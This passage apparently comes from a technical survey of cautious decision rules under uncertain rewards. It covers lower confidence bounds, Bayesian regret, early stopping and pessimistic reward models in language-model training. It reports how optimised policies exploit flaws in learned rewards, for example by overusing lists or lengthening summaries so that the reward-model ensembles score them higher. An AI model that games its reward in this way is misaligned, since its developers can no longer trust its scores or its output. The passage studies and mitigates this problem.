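Sampling error alone justifies less caution than the usual settings imply. Suppose the developer's 5% comes from 3 flawed reward models among the last 60. A standard calculation then gives an upper limit of about 12% for the true rate, with 95% confidence. A tail share of about 40% or a KL budget of about 0.04 would raise the probability of a flaw from 5% to 12%, and full use would remain the best choice. Brown and colleagues describe tails of 10% or less as typical for risk-sensitive applications, and these raise the probability to at least 50%. A developer who uses such a tail needs another reason, such as a dislike of large losses or a suspicion that the next reward model will be worse than the last 60.

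The entropic rule makes the dislike of losses easier to examine. As Zou and colleagues note, it ranks options exactly as a person with constant absolute risk aversion would, whose attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how well off they already are. At β = 10, such a person would refuse a gamble with an even chance of losing 7 points, however large the possible gain. At β = 100, they would accept it for a possible gain of about 7.5. Few people would say the first description fits them, and users or their representatives could say which gambles they would accept without knowing anything about reward models.

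Hahami and colleagues propose using the same β for the adversary's penalty and the policy's KL penalty by default, so that developers don't have to choose the adversary's separately. Lowering β then makes the policy optimise harder and also makes it more cautious about uncertain answers. It is sensible for caution to increase with optimisation, but they acknowledge that the two numbers play different roles and needn't be equal. Developers usually set the KL penalty to get good training results, so its value is a poor guide to how wrong the reward might be.

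The most common practice is to tune the number on held-out data, as Zou and colleagues do. Li and colleagues also treat ρ as a parameter to select by validation, because nobody knows the actual size of the error. In their simulation, the ρ selected by validation equalled the true error, but they had built that error into the validation test. A developer can tune this way for noisy labels or disagreeing judges, since held-out judgements contain both. If no held-out judgement exposes a flaw, tuning will favour the setting that does best when the flaw is absent, which will usually be the least cautious one.

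## What caution costs when choosing from fixed data

When no held-out judgement exposes the flaw, tuning can't show how much expected value a developer loses by being cautious. The developer can still calculate the loss from the probabilities they actually hold, by subtracting the cautious option's expected value from the highest expected value of any option. In the developer's table with p = 0.05, the expected value of limited use is 2.9 units lower than that of full use, and the expected value of keeping the current system is 8.5 units lower.

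Like buying insurance, choosing cautiously gives up some expected value to reduce the worst loss. When the probability p of a flawed reward is 0.05, limited use gives up 2.9 units compared with full use and cuts the loss under a flawed reward from 20 to 2. Keeping the current system gives up another 5.6 units to remove the remaining 2. The amount that limited use gives up is 4 − 22p, so it is 3.8 at p = 0.01 and zero at p = 2/11. A developer who is wrong about p will also be wrong about this amount. If p is actually 0.30, limited use is worth 2.6 units more than full use.

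### Choosing by the lower confidence bound

Much of the theory about the downside of caution concerns a simple problem with K options, each with an unknown mean reward between 0 and 1. The developer has some past ratings of each option and can't collect more.

Picking the option with the best average rating is the obvious rule, but it can fail, as Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues show in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021). Suppose the best option always earns 1/2 and has nearly all the ratings, while nine other options have one rating each and earn 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. There is a 92% chance that at least one of the nine has a rating of 1, in which case the developer picks an option worth half as much as the best. This is the optimiser's curse again, and a larger dataset doesn't rule it out. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for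 any number of ratings from 500 up, some problem of this kind has an expected loss of almost 0.3, even though over 90% of the ratings are of the best option.

Their remedy is to pick the option with the highest lower confidence bound:

average rating − √(log(2K/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of ratings of that option and δ is the accepted probability of error. With K = 10 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 1.73 for an option with one rating and 0.05 for an option with 1,000. An option with one perfect rating then scores −0.73, while the best option scores 0.45. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with the upper confidence bound, which adds a margin instead of subtracting one, so that a system that can still experiment will try uncertain options.

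The case for the lower bound rests on coverage. Let b be an option's penalty, and suppose every true mean lies within b of its average rating. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give a short proof that they believe was already folklore:

value of best − value of pick ≤ value of best − lower bound of pick ≤ value of best − lower bound of best ≤ 2 · b(best).

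The chosen option is worth at least its lower bound, and no other option has a higher lower bound. So the loss depends only on how well the data cover the best option. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes this as relaxing the requirement that the data cover all policies to a requirement that they cover a single policy. The same proof works for any other option, so the chosen option is never much worse than any option with plenty of ratings.

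Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 ratings are of the best option. With 90% probability, the bound of Rashidinejad and colleagues limits the loss to 0.15 when there are ten options and to only 0.26 when there are a million. This is encouraging for language models, which can give an enormous number of answers to any prompt.

Choosing by the lower bound isn't always the best use of the data. If more than half of the ratings are of the best option, perhaps because skilled people chose what to try, the developer can pick the option rated most often. With an expected 60% share of 1,000 ratings, the chance of error is below one in 700 million. But this method picks the wrong option whenever people tried another one more often than the best. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the lower bound's penalty achieves the best possible rate in both situations, although this limitation disappears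 when the developer must choose for two or more prompts.

More importantly for a learned reward, the penalty covers only sampling error, so it gives no protection against answers that raters consistently overrate.

### Why the worst case doesn't favour pessimism

Coverage bounds make pessimism look like the natural choice for fixed data. Xiao and colleagues tested this by comparing a whole family of rules, which pick the option with the highest value of

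average rating + α/√n.

A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, a positive α an optimistic one, and α = 0 a neutral one. The number of ratings for each option is fixed in advance, and regret is averaged over the randomness in the ratings.

They prove that no rule of any kind can guarantee a worst-case regret below a constant times 1/√(n_min), where n_min is the number of ratings of the least-rated option. They also prove that every rule in the family comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit, as long as α isn't too large in either direction. By this standard, optimism is as good as pessimism even when trying an uncertain option teaches nothing.

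An adversary can always exploit the option with the fewest ratings, making it excellent if the rule avoids it and poor if the rule picks it. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) explains why this doesn't contradict Rashidinejad and colleagues, who fix how well the data cover the best option before the adversary chooses.

The equivalence is also loose, because rules that differ greatly in practice can all satisfy the guarantee of Xiao and colleagues. With ten options and 1,000 ratings of each, the guarantee is a regret of at most 0.70, on a scale where the largest possible regret is 1.

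A more demanding standard is to do nearly as well on every problem as the best rule for that problem. To keep this from being trivial, Xiao and colleagues compare only with rules whose worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the minimum. They prove that no rule meets the standard, using two options and a pair of mirror-image problems. A rule that leans towards one option does extremely well on one problem and worse on the other, and no single rule can nearly match the best rule for each.

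The theorem can matter little in practice because it is about ratios, and the numbers in a ratio can be tiny. In the proof, the two options are worth 1 and 0 when each has 100 ratings, and the neutral rule then picks the wrong one less than once in a trillion times. A specialist's error rate is many times smaller, but no developer would care about the difference.

What matters more in practice is which problems suit which rule:

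| Rule | Does well when |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic | At least one good option has many ratings |
| Optimistic | For some good option, everything worse has many ratings |
| Neutral | Some good option and everything worse have many ratings |

In simulations with 100 options, the pessimistic rule won when the data concentrated on the best or tenth-best option. The optimistic rule won when the good options had very few ratings and the rest had many. With two options, each rule won about half the time. The pessimistic rule's share of wins rose quickly towards 100% as the number of options grew, because a random selection of options with many ratings will probably include a good one but is very unlikely to include all the bad ones.

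Human judgements on a language model usually satisfy the pessimistic rule's condition, since the reference policy already gives many decent answers, but other data may not. In *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) complain that benchmarks almost always use data from a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, which is unrealistic and favours pessimistic methods. They also prove that data from a policy fixed in advance can be nearly useless for long tasks. If a task has ten steps, four actions at each step and only one right sequence, a policy that acts at random follows that sequence about once in a million attempts, and pessimism can't make up for data that lacks it.

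### A criterion that does favour it

Xiao and colleagues also found a criterion that separates the rules. It divides the regret on each problem by how hard it is to estimate the best option's value when you already know which option is best. By this measure, the pessimistic rule stays within a logarithmic factor of the best possible result, while the neutral and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily worse.

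For example, suppose answer A has 10,000 ratings and is worth 0.5, answer B has four ratings that average 0.6, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The pessimistic rule picks A, and the other two pick B.

| | B is worth 0.2 | B is worth 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Regret from picking A | 0 | 0.3 |
| Regret from picking B | 0.3 | 0 |
| Difficulty of estimating the best value | about 0.01 | about 0.5 |
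| Weighted regret from picking A | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted regret from picking B | 30 | 0 |

Without the weights, missing a good answer that hardly anyone rated is as bad as abandoning a well-tested answer for a worse one. With them, the first mistake matters very little compared with the second. Many developers would agree with that priority, but it is built into the weights. Xiao and colleagues therefore call the result a characterisation of pessimism. It describes what a developer must care about for the lower bound to be the right choice. A developer who minds missed opportunities as much as losses has no reason to use those weights.

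### When a penalty raises regret

A Bayesian analysis can make the lower bound look even worse. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2024) keeps the data fixed and treats the true reward as uncertain, with a posterior distribution. It defines Bayesian regret as the smallest number that regret stays at or below with probability 1 − δ. This is a high-confidence quantile, or value at risk, whereas the Bayes criterion minimises average regret.

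In the developer's table at p = 0.05, the 90% quantile of regret is 0 for full use, 4 for limited use and 10 for the current system, so full use is best. The 96% quantiles are 20, 4 and 10, so limited use is best by that criterion.

Petrik and colleagues argue that penalising uncertainty is the wrong way to reduce this kind of regret. An uncertain option has a large possible downside, but it may also be much better than the safe one, and regret includes the missed gain. Suppose one option is certainly worth 0, and ten others have independent normal posteriors with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the penalty is slightly more than two standard deviations, the safe option has the highest lower bound.

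| Choice | Average regret | 90% quantile of regret |
|---|---:|---:|
| The safe option | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| One of the uncertain options | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| An equal mixture of all ten | 1.5 | 2.2 |

The penalty lowers the average by 2 units and raises the quantile. Petrik and colleagues prove that the lower bound's disadvantage in problems of this type can be arbitrarily large, because it grows in proportion to the standard deviation. The mixture does better than a single uncertain option because it always includes some of whichever option turns out to be best.

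Their algorithm, BRMOB (Bayesian Regret Minimization for Offline Bandits), looks for mixtures like this. The regret of a policy π is the largest advantage that any option has over it. With a normal posterior, option a's advantage is normally distributed, with some mean m_a and standard deviation s_a, but the largest of many advantages isn't normal and has no simple formula. BRMOB therefore minimises an upper limit on the quantile:

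1. Divide the permitted error δ equally among the K options. With probability at least 1 − δ, no advantage exceeds the largest value of m_a + z·s_a, where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ/K.
2. Find the mixture that makes this limit as low as possible. This is a convex problem that standard software solves efficiently.
3. Hold the mixture fixed, divide δ among the options in the way that tightens the limit most, and solve for the mixture again.
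4. After a few rounds, return the mixture with the lowest limit.

In the example, the initial limit for the equal mixture is 2.24, close to the true value of 2.2. BRMOB can also use another limit, which depends on the number of features that describe the options. This limit is tighter when there are many options but few features.

Petrik and colleagues compared BRMOB with three other methods on artificial problems with 5 to 100 options, using the 90% quantile. BRMOB had the lowest regret overall, particularly when the posterior was still very uncertain. It had the most difficulty when the options far outnumbered the features. Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean beat the lower-confidence-bound method, and none of the penalty sizes they tried reversed this.

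These results are consistent with the failure that Rashidinejad and colleagues describe, because the posterior mean isn't the raw average. Suppose a developer's prior knowledge about each of the nine poor options is as informative as four earlier ratings that average 1/4. After one rating of 1, the posterior mean is (4 × 1/4 + 1)/5 = 0.4, below the best option's 0.5, so the developer chooses correctly without any penalty. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean would be 2/3, and the developer would choose wrongly.

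So a penalty for uncertainty partly substitutes for a good prior, and adding one to a good posterior can sacrifice gains for protection the posterior already provides. The tests of BRMOB can't show what happens with a bad posterior, because they measured regret under the same posterior that the methods used. If a developer's posterior puts high probability on an overrated answer being good, BRMOB will rely on that same mistaken probability. The lower bound also remains the right criterion for someone who wants a high guaranteed value and doesn't mind missed gains. The disagreement is therefore largely between maximin value and minimax regret, with quantiles in place of worst cases.

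### Stopping before the true reward can fall

The rules so far are for choosing among separate options. Training changes a policy gradually, so a developer can also be cautious by stopping early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping point from an assumed limit on how wrong the learned reward is.

Karwowski and colleagues represent each policy by its visitation frequencies f, as Regan and Boutilier do. The possible values of f form a polytope, and each reward corresponds to a direction in which value rises fastest. They measure the angle between the directions of the learned and true rewards after removing components that don't affect the ranking of policies. This angle is a STARC metric that runs from 0° for identical rankings to 180° for opposite ones.

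Suppose training starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest. At first it moves straight in the learned reward's direction, so the true reward also rises if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. Eventually the path reaches a face of the polytope and has to turn to follow it. Each further turn takes the path further from the learned reward's direction, and the true reward may start to fall after one of these turns.

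Let θ be the largest angle that the developer thinks possible between the two rewards. If the path is moving at an angle φ to the learned reward, it could be moving at up to φ + θ to the true one. The true reward can fall only if that sum exceeds 90°, which happens when cos φ is below sin θ. The developer can check this without knowing the true reward, because cos φ determines how quickly the learned reward is rising. Training should stop before the first step from f to f′ for which

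(J(π′, r̂) − J(π, r̂)) / ‖f′ − f‖ < sin θ · ‖r̂‖,

where ‖r̂‖ is the length of the learned reward after the same components have gone. At θ = 10°, training stops when the learned reward rises at less than 17% of the fastest rate possible, and at θ = 30° it stops at 50%.

Every step up to the stopping point raises the true reward, whichever reward within the angle θ is the true one. Karwowski and colleagues call this stopping point worst-case optimal "in a certain sense", since the next step would lower at least one reward that is still possible. If the training method doesn't follow the steepest path, it may stop too early, but it is still guaranteed not to lower the true reward. That guarantee may fail if θ is too small.

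This protection can sacrifice much of the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small grids, trees and random environments. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. With early stopping, it never fell, but the average loss of true reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. Losses also varied widely between runs. The median loss was about 0.1% in random environments and over 40% in a grid beside a cliff. In some runs, stopping early raised the final true reward. Losses were generally smaller when the angle was smaller.

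Most of the time, the developer gives up further gains to prevent a fall that wouldn't have happened. The rule also has to hold for every reward within the angle, even very unlikely ones, so it may stop the developer at a point where one possible reward would start to fall but nearly all the others would continue to rise.

The experiments also had the advantage of a known true reward, whereas a developer has to estimate θ. This may be difficult, because Skalse and Abate showed that no method of learning from demonstrations can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 if the assumed discount factor is at all wrong. If the distance is measured as half the L2 distance, 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°. The rule would then stop training as soon as the learned reward rose at less than 87% of the fastest possible rate, which might happen at the first turn.

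Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgement to estimate the angle directly. They also sketch a procedure that pauses at each stopping point, collects more information about the true reward, and continues with a better learned reward and a smaller θ. They prove that the procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward if the information eventually reduces the angle to zero.

### When feedback continues after the choice

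Optimism becomes more useful when a developer can collect more data, because trying an uncertain option can improve later choices. Sentenac and colleagues study a developer who starts with fixed data and then makes T further choices, seeing a result after each one. If T is small, choosing by the lower confidence bound works well, at least when the existing data favour good options. If T is large, this rule can do badly because it may never select a good option that has few ratings, in which case its total regret grows in proportion to T. Total regret under the upper confidence bound grows more slowly, roughly in proportion to √T.

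In one of their simulations, ten options worth at most 0.5 had 200 ratings each. Ten others had no ratings; nine of these were worth 0.25 and one was worth 0.75. Ignoring the unrated options gives up 0.25 per round. Trying each of them 50 times loses 100 units in total compared with always choosing the best rated option, and the developer recovers that loss after another 400 rounds with the 0.75 option. So the lower bound, which avoids unrated options, did better over 200 rounds, but the upper bound, which tries them, did better over 2,000.

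A developer often doesn't know how long a system will remain in use, so Sentenac and colleagues' algorithm, OTO (offline-to-online), uses an exploration budget to switch between the two rules. OTO sets a benchmark slightly below the value that the original data guarantee. Making the lower-bound choice adds to the budget, while exploration that might earn less than the benchmark reduces it. In each round, OTO tries the upper-bound choice if the budget allows and otherwise makes the lower-bound choice. A parameter α controls the size of the budget, and at α = 0 the algorithm never explores.

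With a known T, OTO falls short of the policy that produced the original data by at most (1 + α)β per round with high probability, where β measures the sampling uncertainty about that policy's value. Its regret against the best option is at most the bound for the upper-confidence rule plus a term that shrinks as α grows. The first guarantee can be very weak. With the settings used in the 2,000-round simulation, it permits a shortfall of about 0.51 per round, which is more than the 0.5 the original policy earned. In practice OTO did much better, usually finishing near the better of the two rules.

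They also tested it on a choice between models that select online advertisements. Six of the candidates, the majority, had been trained on data from an earlier model's own selections. All six looked better than the earlier model on held-out selections of the same kind but were worse on an unbiased sample. Choosing by the biased test consistently performed worst. When one candidate was better than the earlier model, choosing by the lower bound performed best over 3,000 rounds, and choosing by the upper bound performed best over 300,000. When no candidate was better, choosing by the lower bound performed best over both periods.

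*Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) extends the budget to options that share features, where a result for one option also gives information about others. Regret then depends on the number of features instead of the number of options, which matters when there are too many options to try separately.

A system can also plan to learn without an explicit budget. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to maximise its average result over a posterior and to adapt once deployed. In their simplest test, the data covered only one of two options. An agent with a large uncertainty penalty always chose the familiar option, while the Bayesian agent tried the unfamiliar one and then settled on whichever was better. The Bayesian agent lost slightly when the unfamiliar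 option was worse and gained much more when it was clearly better. Across 33 standard simulated-task datasets, their full method roughly matched the leading conservative methods, and on the realistic tasks it did best on low-quality data.

The developer can use the same idea at p = 0.05. Suppose the table gives values per month, and the developer starts with full use for 1% of users and limited use for the rest. If the first month reveals whether the reward is sound, the developer can choose full use or the current system for everyone after that. Compared with full use for everyone from the start, the developer gives up about 2.9 units once, whereas with permanently limited use the developer would give up some value every month. If the reward is flawed, the loss in the first month is about 2.2 units instead of 20.

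A one-month trial with 1% of users works only if it is large and long enough to expose the flaw, and if the developer can undo any harm to those users. If the flaw takes a year to appear, or makes answers worse in ways that users don't notice, the trial won't reveal it, and the developer will have to choose using much the same evidence as before.

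## Pessimistic reward models in language-model training

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true reward, and collecting enough human ratings to estimate it is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the pairs, optimised language models against these, and tracked the gold model's scores for the language models' answers. Many later tests of pessimistic reward models use the same design.

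### How the true score rises and falls

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the learned score kept rising. For best-of-n selection, the gain in gold score closely followed

gain = d · (a − b · d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at d = a/(2b) and disappears at twice that distance. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, for example, the best n is about 148. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

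For reinforcement learning, b · log d replaces b · d, so the gold score falls more slowly. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same degree of optimisation. A limit on divergence that works for one method may therefore be wrong for the other.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty made training settle at a lower divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

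If the true reward and the noise in the learned score were independent and normally distributed, the optimiser's curse would slow the rise in the true reward but never reverse it. As Gao and colleagues point out, the fall in the gold score therefore requires some other kind of error, for example one that is larger for unusual answers.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and asked how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain was roughly proportional to

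√(the smaller of log M and K).

This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It implies that increasing the data from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the largest possible gain by only about a quarter. Their theoretical model accounts for this small increase. In the model, answers have independent, normally distributed rewards, so M comparisons give information only about the answers compared, of which there are at most 2M. The policy can do no better than pick the best of these, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws.

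The upper limit applies to any way of using the comparisons, so a pessimistic rule can prevent losses but can't exceed that limit. The theory also suggests that the KL divergence from optimisation, K, should grow in step with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

### Five reward models instead of one

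Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the gold-model design to test their three ensemble rules: the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, which differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. In half of the experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the preference labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

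The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500. With 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) raised the final gold score over that of the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty never overoptimised, and the mean did so only with noisy labels.

Coste and colleagues also tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to stop overoptimisation, and this kept the gold score well below what the ensembles achieved.

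With noisy labels, the variance of the ensemble members' scores rose to about 2.5 times its starting level when PPO optimised the mean, but to only about 1.2 times with the variance penalty. Optimising the mean had led the policy to answers that some members overrated and others did not, which the penalty helped prevent.

For best-of-n, moving from one reward model to five mattered more than the choice between an average-case and a worst-case rule. The larger gain with noisy labels suggests that the ensembles mainly cancelled random errors. Coste and colleagues concluded that they had practically eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n, which is true of their experiments. But all the ensemble members started from the same pretrained model, and the preferences came from another neural network, the gold model. An answer that the gold model scored highly would have counted as good even if people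 would have disliked it.

### Errors that the members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion a few months later. For two of their three tasks, summarisation and helpful dialogue, they trained the reward models on human preferences. They pretrained a language model five times from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. The largest averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet more than half the time, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different answers out of the same 16.

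They then compared two kinds of ensemble, each with five members. In a finetune ensemble, the members came from one pretrained model, as they did in the experiments of Coste and colleagues. In a pretrain ensemble, each member had its own. With best-of-n summaries, a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the reference policy this often:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
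|---|---:|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of a finetune ensemble | 87.3% |
| Mean of a pretrain ensemble | 90.0% |

The differences between rules for combining reward models' scores were small. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum worse overall. Under reinforcement learning, overoptimisation was most common with single reward models and least common with pretrain ensembles, but even those didn't eliminate it.

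The amount of overoptimisation measured depended on the judge. It was lower with the larger reward model, which was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, than with a separate language model that was not trained on those data. A developer who checks a policy with a judge trained on the same comparisons may therefore miss the errors the policy has learned to exploit.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five changes in the policies' behaviour that ensembles didn't prevent. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's answers did. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. A policy trained for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. In each case, every member of the ensemble rewarded the change. People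 had slightly preferred longer summaries, for instance, and the reward models extended this preference to lengths that rarely occurred in the data.

Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy away from that data, where the ensemble's members may all make the same extrapolation errors.

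### Why the minimum can miss the worst case

A member's score for an answer is the sum of three parts:

true reward + shared error + the member's own error.

Taking the minimum over members reduces only the last part. Suppose the reward in the developer's table is flawed, so full use is worth −20. All the members overrate full use by 30 points, and each also has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Their scores average 10. The lowest of five scores averages 8.8, and the lowest of a hundred averages 7.5. The variance penalty that Coste and colleagues used for best-of-n would lower the mean of five scores by about 0.4, to 9.6. All of these exceed 6, the value of limited use under a sound reward, so the developer would still choose full use.

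The minimum over an ensemble is a worst case over only the rewards that the developer fitted. Maximin value would take the worst case over every reward that fits the data, which is a much larger set. Ensemble members with the same pretraining, data and training method are likely to be similar rewards from that set. The minimum protects the developer only if, for each answer that the policy might exploit, at least one ensemble member does not overrate it.

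Averaging has the same limit. Suppose answers' true rewards have a variance of 1, each ensemble member's error also has a variance of 1, and the members share half of that error variance. If the true rewards, shared errors and individual errors are independent and normally distributed, then with one reward model, on average half of a high score's lead over the mean score reflects higher true reward. Averaging five members raises this to 63%, and averaging an unlimited number raises it only to 67%. If the members shared no errors, it would be 83% with five members and would approach 100% as the ensemble grew.

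A larger ensemble also makes agreement less informative. In this example, shared errors account for half of the error variance in one model's score but 83% in the mean of five. The highest-scoring answers are then increasingly ones that all the models overrate, and these errors don't show up as disagreement between the models.

The obvious remedy is to make the ensemble members more independent. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that pretraining them separately helps, but this takes a lot of compute. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, instead attached three small output layers to one shared network and used the lowest of the three scores. This worked about as well as taking the minimum over three complete reward models, with less memory and training time. The three output layers share so much of the network that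 their errors can't be very independent, so the errors of the three complete models may not have been either. Neither approach helps with errors in the human judgements, since every member learns from them.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

If disagreement can't reveal shared errors, a developer can instead be cautious about answers unlike the training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies an answer as unsupported if it contains a token (a word or word fragment) that wouldn't occur at that point in the reward model's training data. Unsupported answers became more common as the language model's training went on. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported answers, but on only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones, where guessing would get 50%.

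Dai and colleagues' method gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value and leaves the other values unchanged. They prove that the policy then keeps improving, as measured by the learned reward, until it is the best policy that uses only supported tokens. The method applies maximin to unfamiliar answers and uses the learned reward for the rest. It would probably not stop a policy from overusing lists, because lists occur in the data and each of their tokens would be supported.

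Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, propose a graded version for best-of-n:

1. Generate ordinary answers with the language model.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's internal state when it reads those answers.
3. For each new answer, measure how wrong the prediction is. A large error suggests that the answer is unusual.
4. Subtract a multiple of that error from the reward model's score, and return the answer with the highest result.

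The small network needs prompts but no human judgements. Yu and colleagues trained it on school-level mathematics problems from GSM8K and tested the method on those, on harder mathematics and on a set of varied reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and then at n = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
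| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

At n = 512, the penalty added nearly 10 points on GSM8K and prevented a collapse on BigBench-Hard. On the two harder sets, however, the penalty worked best without the reward model's score, so returning the most typical answer was better than using the learned reward at all. A developer with results like these should reject the reward for those tasks rather than just apply it more cautiously.

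Part of the gain may come from penalizing unusual formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer also ignored the required format, which made it unusual. This kind of penalty can't catch an error that is typical of the language model's answers.

Yu and colleagues also give a guarantee for a simplified setting with linear rewards. Under strong conditions, the method's advantage over ordinary best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √(log n), and its shortfall from the best of the n answers becomes negligible relative to that answer's reward. These conditions are hard to check for a real reward model. A better predictor can make the penalty less effective, because one that also predicts the reward model's state on unusual answers no longer flags them. In their tests, the networks that fitted the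 training answers most closely gave lower accuracy at large n.

The weight of the penalty also affects accuracy. On GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% when the penalty had a fifth of the total weight and 81.0% when it had four fifths. Yu and colleagues could tell which weight was better because a program can check the answers. Such checks are rarely possible where developers depend on a learned reward.

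### Requiring several policies to agree

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy directly on comparisons, so there are no reward-model scores to combine. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) takes the minimum over policies instead. Its method, PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization), splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one policy on each, using a slightly cautious version of the DPO loss. An answer's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability that any policy gives it, apart from a correction for each prompt.

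Suppose three policies give these probabilities to three possible answers, and ignore the correction:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Lowest | Final probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer A | 50% | 40% | 45% | 40% | 73% |
| Answer B | 40% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 9% |
| Answer C | 10% | 55% | 45% | 10% | 18% |

Answer C is the most likely answer under one policy and ties for most likely under another, but the remaining policy rarely produces it, so its final probability is low.

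A real prompt has too many possible answers to find the lowest probability for each. Barla and colleagues therefore draw an answer from one policy and accept it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives that answer, divided by the probability the sampled policy gives it. If they reject the answer, they draw again. In the example, they would accept 55% of draws. Generation takes longer when the policies disagree, and for their large experiments they used a faster approximation that combines the policies one token at a time.

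For finite lists of prompts and answers, PEPO provably does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well. The lower confidence bound gives the same kind of guarantee. Unlike the earlier cautious versions of DPO it is compared with, PEPO doesn't require knowing which policy produced the data. But the theorem is far from practice. With one prompt, 1,000 possible answers and a 5% chance of error, it requires 59 policies, while the main experiments worked best with two or three. The theorem's bound on the loss also grows in proportion to the number of possible answers.

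On AlpacaEval 2, a standard set of instructions, ordinary DPO's win rate against the starting model rose during the first few passes through the data and then dropped significantly. PEPO's win rate rose and then held steady. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO's win rate peaked at 76.1%, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other cautious versions of DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Adding more policies eventually made the 7-billion-parameter models worse because each policy had less training data.

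Separate subsets make the policies' sampling errors more independent than they were in the ensembles of Coste and colleagues. But the policies still start from the same model and learn from the same kind of judgements, so they may all come to overproduce whatever the judges overrate.

### Caution before further training

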